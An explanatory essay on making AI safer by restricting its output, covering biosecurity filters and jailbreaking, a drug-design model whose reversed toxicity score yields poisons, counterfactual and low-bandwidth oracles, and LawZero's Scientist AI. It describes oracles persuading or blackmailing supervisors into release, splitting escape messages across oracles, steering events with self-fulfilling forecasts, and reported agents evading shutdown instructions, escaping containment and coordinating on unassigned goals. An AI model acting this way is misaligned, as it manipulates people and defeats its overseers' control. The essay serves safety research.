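Users can also get around filters by rewording a request, a practice called jailbreaking. In the computer study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely work, but the participants were answering test questions, many of which a good filter might reasonably let through. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, which prompts the user to try another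 route. But a wrong answer would also mislead any honest scientist whose request the filter had wrongly flagged.

Restricting an AI's output to a very narrow form, such as a single label, also restricts its content. But chatbot users want explanations, and the same kind of text can explain how to make a vaccine or a weapon.

### A drug-design model with one sign reversed

Narrow capability kept the medical image classifier from causing a catastrophe, but it offers no such protection when a model's one task is designing molecules. Urbina and colleagues showed this in 2022 when they reversed part of the scoring in a drug-discovery model and generated about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) cites this figure in its coverage of AI and biological weapons.

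A model of this kind has one part that proposes molecules and another that scores them. The program keeps what the high-scoring molecules have in common, proposes new ones and repeats. A simplified version of the score is b − wt, where b is the molecule's predicted usefulness, t is its predicted toxicity and w is the weight designers give to safety. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes toxicity raise the score, so the program searches for poisons.

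For example, with w = 1, a molecule with b = 0.8 and t = 0.1 scores 0.7, while one with b = 0.7 and t = 0.9 scores −0.2. After the change, the first scores 0.9 and the second 1.6. The change doesn't require training the model on any new chemistry. A toxicity predictor accurate enough to help drug designers avoid poisons is also accurate enough to find them, and removing it would make the drugs more dangerous. Karnofsky's imagined planner could be redirected in the same way, because its utility function was a separate part that the owner could replace.

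The model produced only a list of structures and could not write text, persuade anyone or act. Its restricted output and narrow capability did not make it safe. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* concludes more broadly that expertise in a single dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster. A narrow system's safety depends largely on which task it does.

The experiment did not show that anyone could have made a weapon from the list. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, points out that nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction. Some may be harmless or impossible to make. The list included known chemical-warfare agents, which suggests that the predictions had some value. But a state that wanted a chemical weapon could already make one of those agents, so the extra danger depends on the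 new molecules, about which much less is certain.

### Genomes designed by language models

In later work on viruses, researchers also built and tested the models' designs. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines biological AI models as ones trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, instead of ordinary language. The Evo models, which belong to this group, learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and then produce new sequences.

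In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses may have medical uses and do not infect people. The concern is that somebody could apply similar methods to viruses that do.

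Limiting the content of a genome model's output is harder than filtering a chatbot. A chatbot's filter can check a request written in plain English, but a genome model produces a string of letters, and a filter would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. That is close to the scientific problem that researchers built the model to help with. Evo's developers instead left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This restricts the model's abilities, not just its output, but someone with suitable data and expertise could train a downloaded copy further. Hindustan Times notes that even a fairly small model can design new viruses of this kind after such training.

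Other safeguards are still being developed. In August, the American research organisation RAND (2026) described existing protections as fragmented across companies and governments. It proposed nine measures, including safeguards for freely downloadable models and limiting the most sensitive tools to approved users. By November the United Kingdom had set up a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Google DeepMind plans to explore giving the lab trusted access to its specialised science models.

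### Who gains from each

Chatbots mostly affect how often attacks happen, while design models mostly affect how bad the worst attack could be. A chatbot may enable more people to attempt an attack, because it explains things to someone who does not know the subject. A design model may raise what an expert can achieve, but it gives little help to a beginner, who could not tell a promising sequence from a useless one.

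The two categories overlap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a chatbot than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's concern about well-resourced groups also implies that chatbots can help experts. The tools are becoming more alike as general-purpose models learn to design proteins. Biology may be a poor guide to other fields, because in a cyberattack an AI agent can carry out much of the work itself.

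Researchers have tested chatbots on ordinary people in controlled trials, but the evidence about design models comes mainly from demonstrations by skilled scientists. No comparable trial has measured how much a design model would help a hostile expert.

### Materials, skill and testing

Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, tacit skill (know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down) and a way to test whether a weapon works. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The laboratory trial supports this view, since only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the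 work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the word "tacit" covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells. Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. That claim is harder to accept because so few people in the trial completed the whole sequence, although a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks on it.

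Troubleshooting is the skill AI seems most likely to replace. The newest models in a May 2026 Hindustan Times report scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves on SecureBio's test of practical virology, about as high as teams of leading virologists. A model that can explain why an experiment failed supplies some of the judgement a beginner lacks, but the beginner still has to notice and describe what went wrong.

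Testing is a bigger obstacle for people using design models than for people using chatbots. Someone copying a known weapon knows it has worked before, but someone with 40,000 untested molecules has to test candidates in a laboratory, where each experiment costs money and adds to the risk of detection. Better predictions reduce the number of experiments, but no model yet makes them unnecessary.

Access to materials probably matters most for lone attackers. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information could stop a person with few resources, but that a state programme could find other suppliers and might respond only to the threat of discovery or higher costs. Restrictions on materials are also getting tighter. Biosecurity experts have praised, with reservations, new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

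The sceptics are probably right that these obstacles still stop most people, but the obstacles come from suppliers, laboratories and the difficulty of biology. A company's refusal to sell someone DNA does not make a text-only chatbot itself any safer. If better models or outsourced laboratory work weaken those obstacles, restricting the AI to text will not replace them.

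## Oracles limited to a few bits or to unread answers

Research on oracles concerns the danger that a very capable AI might choose its answers for their effect on the reader. By contrast, diagnostic classifiers, chatbots and drug-design models do harm mostly through their mistakes or the people who use them.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason to think AI would stop at the human level. They warned that a superintelligent system could steer the future towards goals its designers had got wrong. They judged that an oracle, which can only answer questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

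In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list ways an oracle might use its answers to escape, including bribery, blackmail and fake goodwill. In informal role-play experiments, people playing a confined AI have persuaded their supervisors to release them surprisingly often.

Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligent oracle would be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst. In their model, the oracle tries to maximize its reward, release brings the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release. Any ordinary oracle clever enough to find such an answer would give it. They proposed two designs meant to be safe even under these assumptions. One rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody reads, and the other makes it choose from a short list of answers.

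### When a prediction changes the outcome

An oracle can do damage without trying to escape. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company goes bankrupt as predicted, but it might have survived if nobody had heard the prediction.

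This is performative prediction, and rewarding an oracle for accuracy can encourage it. Suppose people ask for the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the oracle publishes a low figure, savers stay calm and the true probability is 5 per cent. If it publishes a high figure, they withdraw their money and the true probability is 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent are both self-fulfilling, because each becomes correct once people read it.

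A common scoring rule for such forecasts squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. If a forecast probability p is correct, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5 per cent and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99 per cent. An oracle that minimises this penalty would therefore ruin the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival.

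An oracle may get its best expected score from a dishonest forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes the best-scoring forecast from a self-fulfilling one, which matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.2 + 0.5p when the public forecast is p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.4, with an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 0 has a lower average penalty, 0.2, even though the event would then have a 20% chance of happening.

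*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways developers might get such an oracle without meaning to. A model may search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Companies may keep whichever models are most accurate, and so favour models that make their own forecasts come true. Or a model trained only on historical data may learn, once in use, that it can influence the outcome.

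### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle separates the reward from the reader's reaction. It works like this:

1. People ask about a quantity F that can be measured later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, label it E and give it a small probability.
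4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic grader stores it, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is highest when the oracle reports the expected value of F. One such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Writing E(F | E) for the expected value of F given an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

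−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²].

Here P(E) is the probability of an erasure, and Var(F | E) measures how much F varies for reasons the oracle cannot predict. The answer o affects neither of these, and it does not affect E(F | E) because that is an average over cases in which nobody reads o. The oracle can reduce only the last squared term, which is 0 when o = E(F | E). Its best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody sees it.

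An oracle gains no reward by writing a message that would persuade its reader to release it. If people read the message, the oracle has already received its reward of 0 and shut down, and if the draw hides the message, nobody is persuaded by it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* reaches the same conclusion by tracing cause and effect in each case.

| | Answer hidden | Answer read |
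|---|---|---|
| Reward | Depends on accuracy | Always 0 |
| Would changing the world help the oracle's score? | Yes | No |
| Can the answer change the world? | No | Yes |

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows two worlds in one diagram, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where nobody does. Nothing in the world where people read the answer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

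The argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the grader. An oracle that could hack the grader, or the grader's source for the share price, could earn reward without being accurate. A simple program that subtracts one number from another is much harder to fool than a person, but the questions people most want to ask a superintelligent oracle often have answers that no simple program can grade.

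### A forecast for another world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. When an erasure hid the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. When the public saw the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and each company's profit became 0.7 times this baseline plus 0.6 times the prediction.

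If a company has a baseline profit of 6, a counterfactual oracle should predict 6, but once the public has seen that prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. For a prediction p to be still correct after the public sees it, it has to satisfy p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 4.2 and p = 10.5.

The network learned to do what the theory requires. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, because the experiment was set up so that a company whose baseline the oracle predicts correctly makes 30 per cent more than the published figure. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of forecast, but it hardly tests safety, since such a small network could not have manipulated anybody.

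*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the forecast describes the wrong world, because it falsely assumes that nobody will read the answer, when anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read it. The objection also applies to the counterfactual questions that LawZero's researchers have suggested for their own AI. The paper's preferred question is what will happen once someone has read the answer. That question may have several self-consistent answers, as in the bank example, and the paper notes that "choosing among them is an act".

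How much the objection matters depends on why someone is asking. An investor wants to know what the company will actually earn, so 6 is the wrong figure. But a bridge inspector wants to know whether the bridge will collapse if nobody is warned. If the answer is yes and the inspector closes the bridge, the forecast was useful even though the collapse never happens. Counterfactual oracles are well suited to warnings about things people can prevent, as long as those people can accept that an erasure will occasionally hide a warning.

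Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a method that could avoid this drawback. The system works out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then performs the same action in the real one. An oracle would use a model in which nobody reads its answer, so designers would not have to hide its real answers from people. But they would need a world model they could edit reliably, and such edits are hard to make in a neural network.

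### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. Its users write a list of permitted answers and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. If the list has m answers, choosing one conveys at most log₂ m bits. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options.

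The text in the last row of this table consists of 500 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. The figures are based on an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Output | Possible outputs | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One 5-bit answer | 32 | 5 bits |
| Two 5-bit answers | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
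| A 500-token text | 10^2,500 | About 8,300 bits |

Most of the 10^2,500 possible texts are gibberish, so a readable text carries much less information than the maximum, though still far more than the other outputs. In practice, people can check a short list of possible answers in advance. At ten seconds each, a careful user could review 32 answers in about five minutes and 1,024 in under three hours. A million would take about four months without a break, and nobody could review all the possible texts.

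Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that users who want to allow general messages estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate, and the length depends on the situation. The number of bits limits how many outcomes an oracle can choose between, but not how bad any of them is. For example, a one-bit answer can start a bank run if the question is whether the bank will fail.

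A low-bandwidth oracle's predictions can still be self-fulfilling, because people read its answers. Suppose users list m = 32 companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (m − r)/(m − 1), where r is the chosen company's final rank. The oracle gets 1 if its chosen company comes first and 0 if it comes last. If the users are rich enough to move prices, the oracle can name a small company and let their purchases push that company to the top.

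Questions are safer when the answer does not affect the outcome, such as which of 32 cities will have the most rain. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions where the answer affects events but does not change which answer is best. For example, if the strongest company would have come first anyway, the oracle does no harm by naming it and pushing its shares a little higher. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

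### Safe answers that are dangerous together

A low-bandwidth oracle has to optimize only for its reward on the current question. If it also optimized for later rewards, it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. Five yes-or-no answers can identify a letter of the alphabet, so twenty can spell a four-letter word and a few thousand can spell out a page of instructions. An oracle that optimizes only for the current reward has no reason to start such a message, because the reward for finishing it would come after the current question.

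Short answers that are safe separately can be dangerous when users combine them from several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine users who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The users ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is safe by itself, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the users can grade the first half only after they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both oracles released.

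The remedy is to check and reward the first answer, shut down that oracle and only then run the second. This works when people can divide a problem into parts and check each answer separately. For example, someone looking for a lost hiking party could ask which half of a map to search, search it, and then ask about a smaller area. It doesn't work for a password, because people can't check half of a password on its own.

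### Which questions each design rules out

A counterfactual oracle can write as much as its users like, but the grader must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and reports the result to the grader. This excludes questions about experiments that nobody would run, such as releasing a new virus, and about events too far in the future to wait for.

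Training is also slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If a random draw hides one answer in a hundred and the oracle needs 1,000 graded examples, users have to ask about 100,000 questions. If each question takes three months to settle, the newest examples the oracle learns from will reflect the markets of three months ago.

Low-bandwidth oracles do not need erasures, but they can only give answers that are already on the list. They can pick the most promising of 32 drug candidates but cannot propose a new one or explain the choice. Neither design allows a long conversation in which the user and the oracle work out what the question means, which rules out much of what people now use chatbots for.

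In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, in a forum post titled *Contest*. One of his examples was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. Users of a low-bandwidth oracle could fund the team it names and another team chosen at random, then reward the oracle a year later if they judge that its team did better. They would not have to define success in advance. But nobody could check all million projects for danger.

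For the counterfactual oracle, Armstrong suggested that users promise to fund two random teams and compare them if the oracle's answer is erased unread. The oracle would name the team it expects to beat others most consistently. Nobody may act on an erased answer, so the named team would then be funded only if it happened to be one of the two, a two-in-a-million chance. An oracle that already understood the world could still work out its best answer, but one that had to learn from experience would almost never get feedback.

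### More than one oracle

The counterfactual design guarantees only that nobody sees one particular answer. After an erasure, users might put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that users must not ask again after an erasure.

That rule is hard to enforce, even within one organisation. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect users to want every answer and to ask the same question again in other words. Information about the hidden answer would then leak out, and the grader would train the oracle on outcomes that the oracle's own forecasts had influenced.

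Rubi and Johannes also consider two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. In the example of the fictional companies, with a baseline of 6, each oracle's best prediction is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's prediction. If one predicts 6, the other's best prediction is 7.8, which makes the first's best prediction 8.88, and so on. Both predictions are optimal only when both are 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that the design was supposed to avoid.

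In this example there is only one such figure, and it is harmless. For the bank there are two, and nothing in the design determines which one the oracles would settle on. To prevent this, either every company with an oracle would have to coordinate, or someone would have to build an oracle that forecasts a world in which no oracles could exist. Rubi and Johannes do not know how to train such an oracle.

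*Joint Scoring Rules* describes rewarding each of two predictors only for beating the other, so a predictor gains nothing by making the world easier to predict if its rival benefits equally. The paper also discusses requesting a separate forecast for each possible human reaction. A forecast influences events only through people's reactions, so one that takes a reaction as given has no further effect to exploit. Competition may work well between systems that really do compete, but two copies of one model might find it easier to cooperate, like the pair of oracles with half a message each.

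Several replies to *Contest* point out that an oracle with no bad motives could still pass on a message from a hostile AI. One entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message its users would write to their past selves a week later. If a hostile AI took over during that week in the world where the answer stayed hidden, it could write the message itself. The oracle would accurately predict that message, and its users would read it.

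This would require a hostile AI to arise within the forecast period and take an interest in a world other than its own. That seems unlikely within a single week. The risk grows if users chain forecasts, each one predicting the next, because a message could then travel back from years ahead. One commenter proposed that users stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides an N-day forecast.

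### When the oracle's aims differ from its reward

All these arguments about incentives depend on the oracle pursuing the reward its designers defined. Training does not guarantee this, because networks with different aims can give the same answers during training.

Rubi and Johannes examine an oracle trained on historical data, where its forecasts did not affect the outcomes. Training could produce a network that ignores its own influence on the world or one that takes it into account. The two would score equally well in training but behave differently once people read their forecasts. Rubi and Johannes consider a network that ignores its influence ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and do not know how to make it more likely. They are more hopeful that training will produce an oracle whose goal covers only one question at a time.

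Occasional erasures give only limited protection against mixed motives. Suppose an oracle aims for a high score but also places a small value on influencing its readers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, distorting its answers lowers the oracle's score in the one hidden case and gains it influence in the other 99. It will distort them if it values the influence from each answer at more than 1/99 of the score it loses. If half the answers were hidden, it would do so only if it valued that influence more than the lost score, but users would lose half of the answers they asked for.

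One entrant in Armstrong's contest admitted that his proposal came with no guarantee about what the trained system would aim at. Low-bandwidth oracles are less exposed to this problem. Even an oracle that aimed to escape could only choose from a fixed list of answers, so the users' safety depends on the list rather than on the oracle's motives. Restricting the output has this advantage over restricting the reward, but only while the list is short enough to check.

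### An agent whose actions are text

Genewein and colleagues classify a question-answering language model as an agent that acts through text. They argue that safety problems remain even if the model's only goal is to make its future predictions more accurate, because that goal gives it an incentive to make events more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

In these terms, an oracle limited to yes or no is an agent with two possible actions, and a chatbot that writes 500 tokens has 10^2,500. Both can fairly be called agents, but they may not be equally dangerous. The danger depends largely on whether the system's reward is affected by what happens after people read its answer. A counterfactual oracle's reward is not, if it works as intended, and an oracle whose reward ends with each question has no incentive to influence how hard the next question is. Genewein and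 colleagues concede that systems with such short horizons could at least partly avoid some of the dangerous incentives.

Removing the oracle's motive to manipulate doesn't change its users' motives or stop other developers from building AIs without these limits. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. In one of the paper's games, treasure lies in one of two places, each player searches one of them, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, their average share rises to three quarters. If the AI tells everyone, it falls back to half.

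For a broad class of such games, Mattsson and colleagues prove that if public advice is good enough to give the defender their best strategy, an attacker who can compute at least as much as the defender can use it to work out their own best strategy. In real conflicts, the two sides' interests are rarely so completely opposed, and in some games revealing part of the truth helps only the defender. But a user who asks an honest oracle how attackers might contaminate a city's water, supposedly to protect it, may learn how to contaminate it.

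Commercial chatbots have none of the protections in the two oracle designs. Their training rewards answers that people have read and liked, and a conversation can continue for months, with each reply shaping the next question. Replies are not limited to a reviewed list, and a single one can run to thousands of words.

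## Scientist AI, which outputs only probabilities

LawZero's Scientist AI receives a statement and returns only the probability that the statement is true. LawZero doesn't rely on this restriction to make the system safe, because a single published probability can start a bank run. The main protection should come from training, which must give the system no preference about what happens after people read its answers.

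Yoshua Bengio, who leads the research, explained why in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and he thinks they pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. One piece of evidence is that models in experiments have disobeyed instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other AIs. Models have no obvious reward for doing this, but people often protect others like themselves. Training on users' approval, which causes sycophancy, then adds an incentive to influence people.

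Rewarding an oracle for its future accuracy would bring back the incentive to make the world easier to predict. In Bengio's extreme example, it could kill everyone to do this. It might also lie now to get more computing power. Limiting each answer to one number makes such a plan harder to carry out but doesn't remove the incentive.

Earlier work on oracles mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that might already have dangerous goals. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a "disinterested" system, one that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. By September 2026 the problem had appeared in practice. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

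### Keeping claims apart from facts

Suppose the training data include a press release that reads "Drug M lowers blood pressure". An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. LawZero would first rewrite the text as a record of who said what, a step its researchers call contextualisation.

| Source | Record in the training data | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's press release | In March 2025 the maker of drug M stated: "Drug M lowers blood pressure" | Communication act |
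| A post on a patients' forum | In May 2025 a patient wrote: "Drug M did nothing for me" | Communication act |
| A trial's data file | Patient 17's systolic blood pressure on 3 June was 128 | Factual observation |

A communication act records only that somebody made a claim, so it can be true even when the claim is false. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as factual observations, and nearly everything else becomes a communication act. The statement "Drug M lowers blood pressure" belongs to a third category, latent variables, which the system can't observe directly and has to assign probabilities.

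Engineers would choose one kind of record for a whole source, such as a database of proofs, rather than judge each sentence. Bengio doubts that a small share of mistakes would matter much. The verified facts are mainly meant to teach the network how to express a claim about the world, so that people can later ask about drugs or politics in the same form.

That lesson has to carry over from mathematics and programming, where verified facts are plentiful, to subjects where they are scarce. Bengio expects any failure to show up as uncertain answers. But the network could instead treat "X is true" as meaning "experts say X" and answer confidently, which would be worse. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network understands such statements well, and they say this assumption needs testing. One of their proposed tests uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or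 what somebody said.

### A probability for each statement

The predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D). This is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a prior P₀, a set of initial probabilities, and updating it on all the training data D.

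Here is how that might work for drug M, with invented numbers. Suppose one in ten drugs of this kind works, and the maker would announce success 95 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't. After the press release, the probability that drug M works is 0.1 × 0.95/(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12 per cent. If the trial's measurements are ten times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one, they raise the probability to about 57 per cent. A hundred websites that copied the press release would not change the probability, since they would have copied it whether or not the drug worked.

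A system that only imitated those websites might repeat the claim as fact. Bengio agreed with his interviewer that current models usually reject well-known conspiracy theories, but thinks they still absorb biases that most people share.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for the records. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must propose, among other statements, that the claim is true. It might also propose "the trial was properly conducted". Suppose Q gives that statement a probability of 70 per cent, and gives drug M a 70 per cent chance of working if the statement is true and 27 per cent if it is false. The combined answer is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 57 per cent. The system can display these statements with its answer, so a doctor who knows the trial was badly run can see how much the answer depends on that statement.

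The training objective reaches its minimum, zero, only when Q matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available models of the world, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor. A real predictor would also only approximate the full posterior, because nobody can compute it exactly.

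### No reward for consequences

LawZero's central rule is consequence-invariant training, which means developers must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause or are hoped to cause. Suppose developers train ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts about drug M turn out best after doctors have read them. This breaks the rule, because that version's forecasts could have turned out best by influencing the doctors. Developers may add the later results to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

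The rule still allows the predictor to learn about consequences. Q can estimate how many patients would switch to drug M after reading a favourable forecast, as long as nothing in training favours one outcome over another.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. Swapping two futures that are equally likely under the prior should make no difference to training. Their example is a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, the marker's chance of moving right equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling.

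A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting a 75 per cent chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was below 10, and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards +10, because left and right are interchangeable in this example. If it favours moves to the right at −3, it must equally favour moves to the left at +3.

It could still steer towards 0, because pushing the marker inwards from both sides is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this. They also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to check by testing a finished system. The plain ban on rewarding consequences is easier to audit, since inspectors can read the training code and ask how developers chose the final version.

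### Withholding risky answers

A scaffold would pass people's questions to Q, and a guardrail would decide whether to release each answer. The guardrail would use the same predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm, H, both if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds the answer. It would then compare the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

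For example, H might be that hundreds of patients abandon a proven treatment and suffer strokes. Suppose Q estimates the risk as 1 in 10,000 if the scaffold withholds the figure for drug M and 1.2 in 10,000 if the scaffold releases it. The log-odds rise by about 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.5 (a rise of about 65 per cent in the odds), so the scaffold releases the figure. If releasing it would triple the risk, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1 and the scaffold would return no prediction.

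Designers can describe H in ordinary language, which is an advantage because nobody has a formula for harm. If the description has several plausible meanings, the predictor should give weight to each, so a dangerous reading raises the estimated risk. People still have to choose the harms and the threshold.

Withholding an answer isn't always safe. A doctor who urgently needs to know whether drug M reacts badly with another medicine may harm the patient if the AI doesn't answer, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects added, they would multiply the odds by about 55. So the safety argument has to assume that the whole series of answers stays within a limit.

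LawZero plans to first use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, but the paper recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Suppose someone asks how likely pharmacies are to run out of drug M this winter. A high forecast could cause the shortage by making them stockpile. This is performative prediction, and the scaffold handles it by looking for a number q that satisfies

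q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q̃ is the answer the scaffold releases. The term "do" means that the predictor treats the release as an event that can change the future, not as evidence about the past. Under this condition, q must still be Q's estimate after Q accounts for the effect of publishing q.

Suppose any forecast below 50 per cent makes the probability of a shortage 10 per cent, and any higher forecast makes it 90 per cent. Then forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both satisfy the condition, and the scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule that people can audit. A sensible rule would be to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, 10 per cent.

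Sometimes no number satisfies the condition. If a high forecast led the maker to produce more, the probability of a shortage might be 10 per cent after a forecast of 50 per cent or more and 90 per cent after a lower one. The scaffold would then release the number that came closest, about 50 per cent, which would be wrong by about 40 points.

In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. Under the newer condition, people get a forecast for the real world. Choosing between a forecast of 10 per cent and one of 90 per cent still influences events, but LawZero puts that choice in readable code, so people can at least see who made it and why.

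### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are too low in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answered. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

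Both terms are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands with about the same loss, which measures a predictor's overall disagreement with the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous before training, when the numbers in the network are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that the product of the fraction and the multiplier is small.

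The argument for a small R_shell is that a major harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that would cause such harm only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

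The real fraction of dangerous predictors could be enormously larger, because the errors might have a common cause. A predictor that misunderstood how people become dependent on chatbots could misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 100 had that misunderstanding, the fraction would be closer to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

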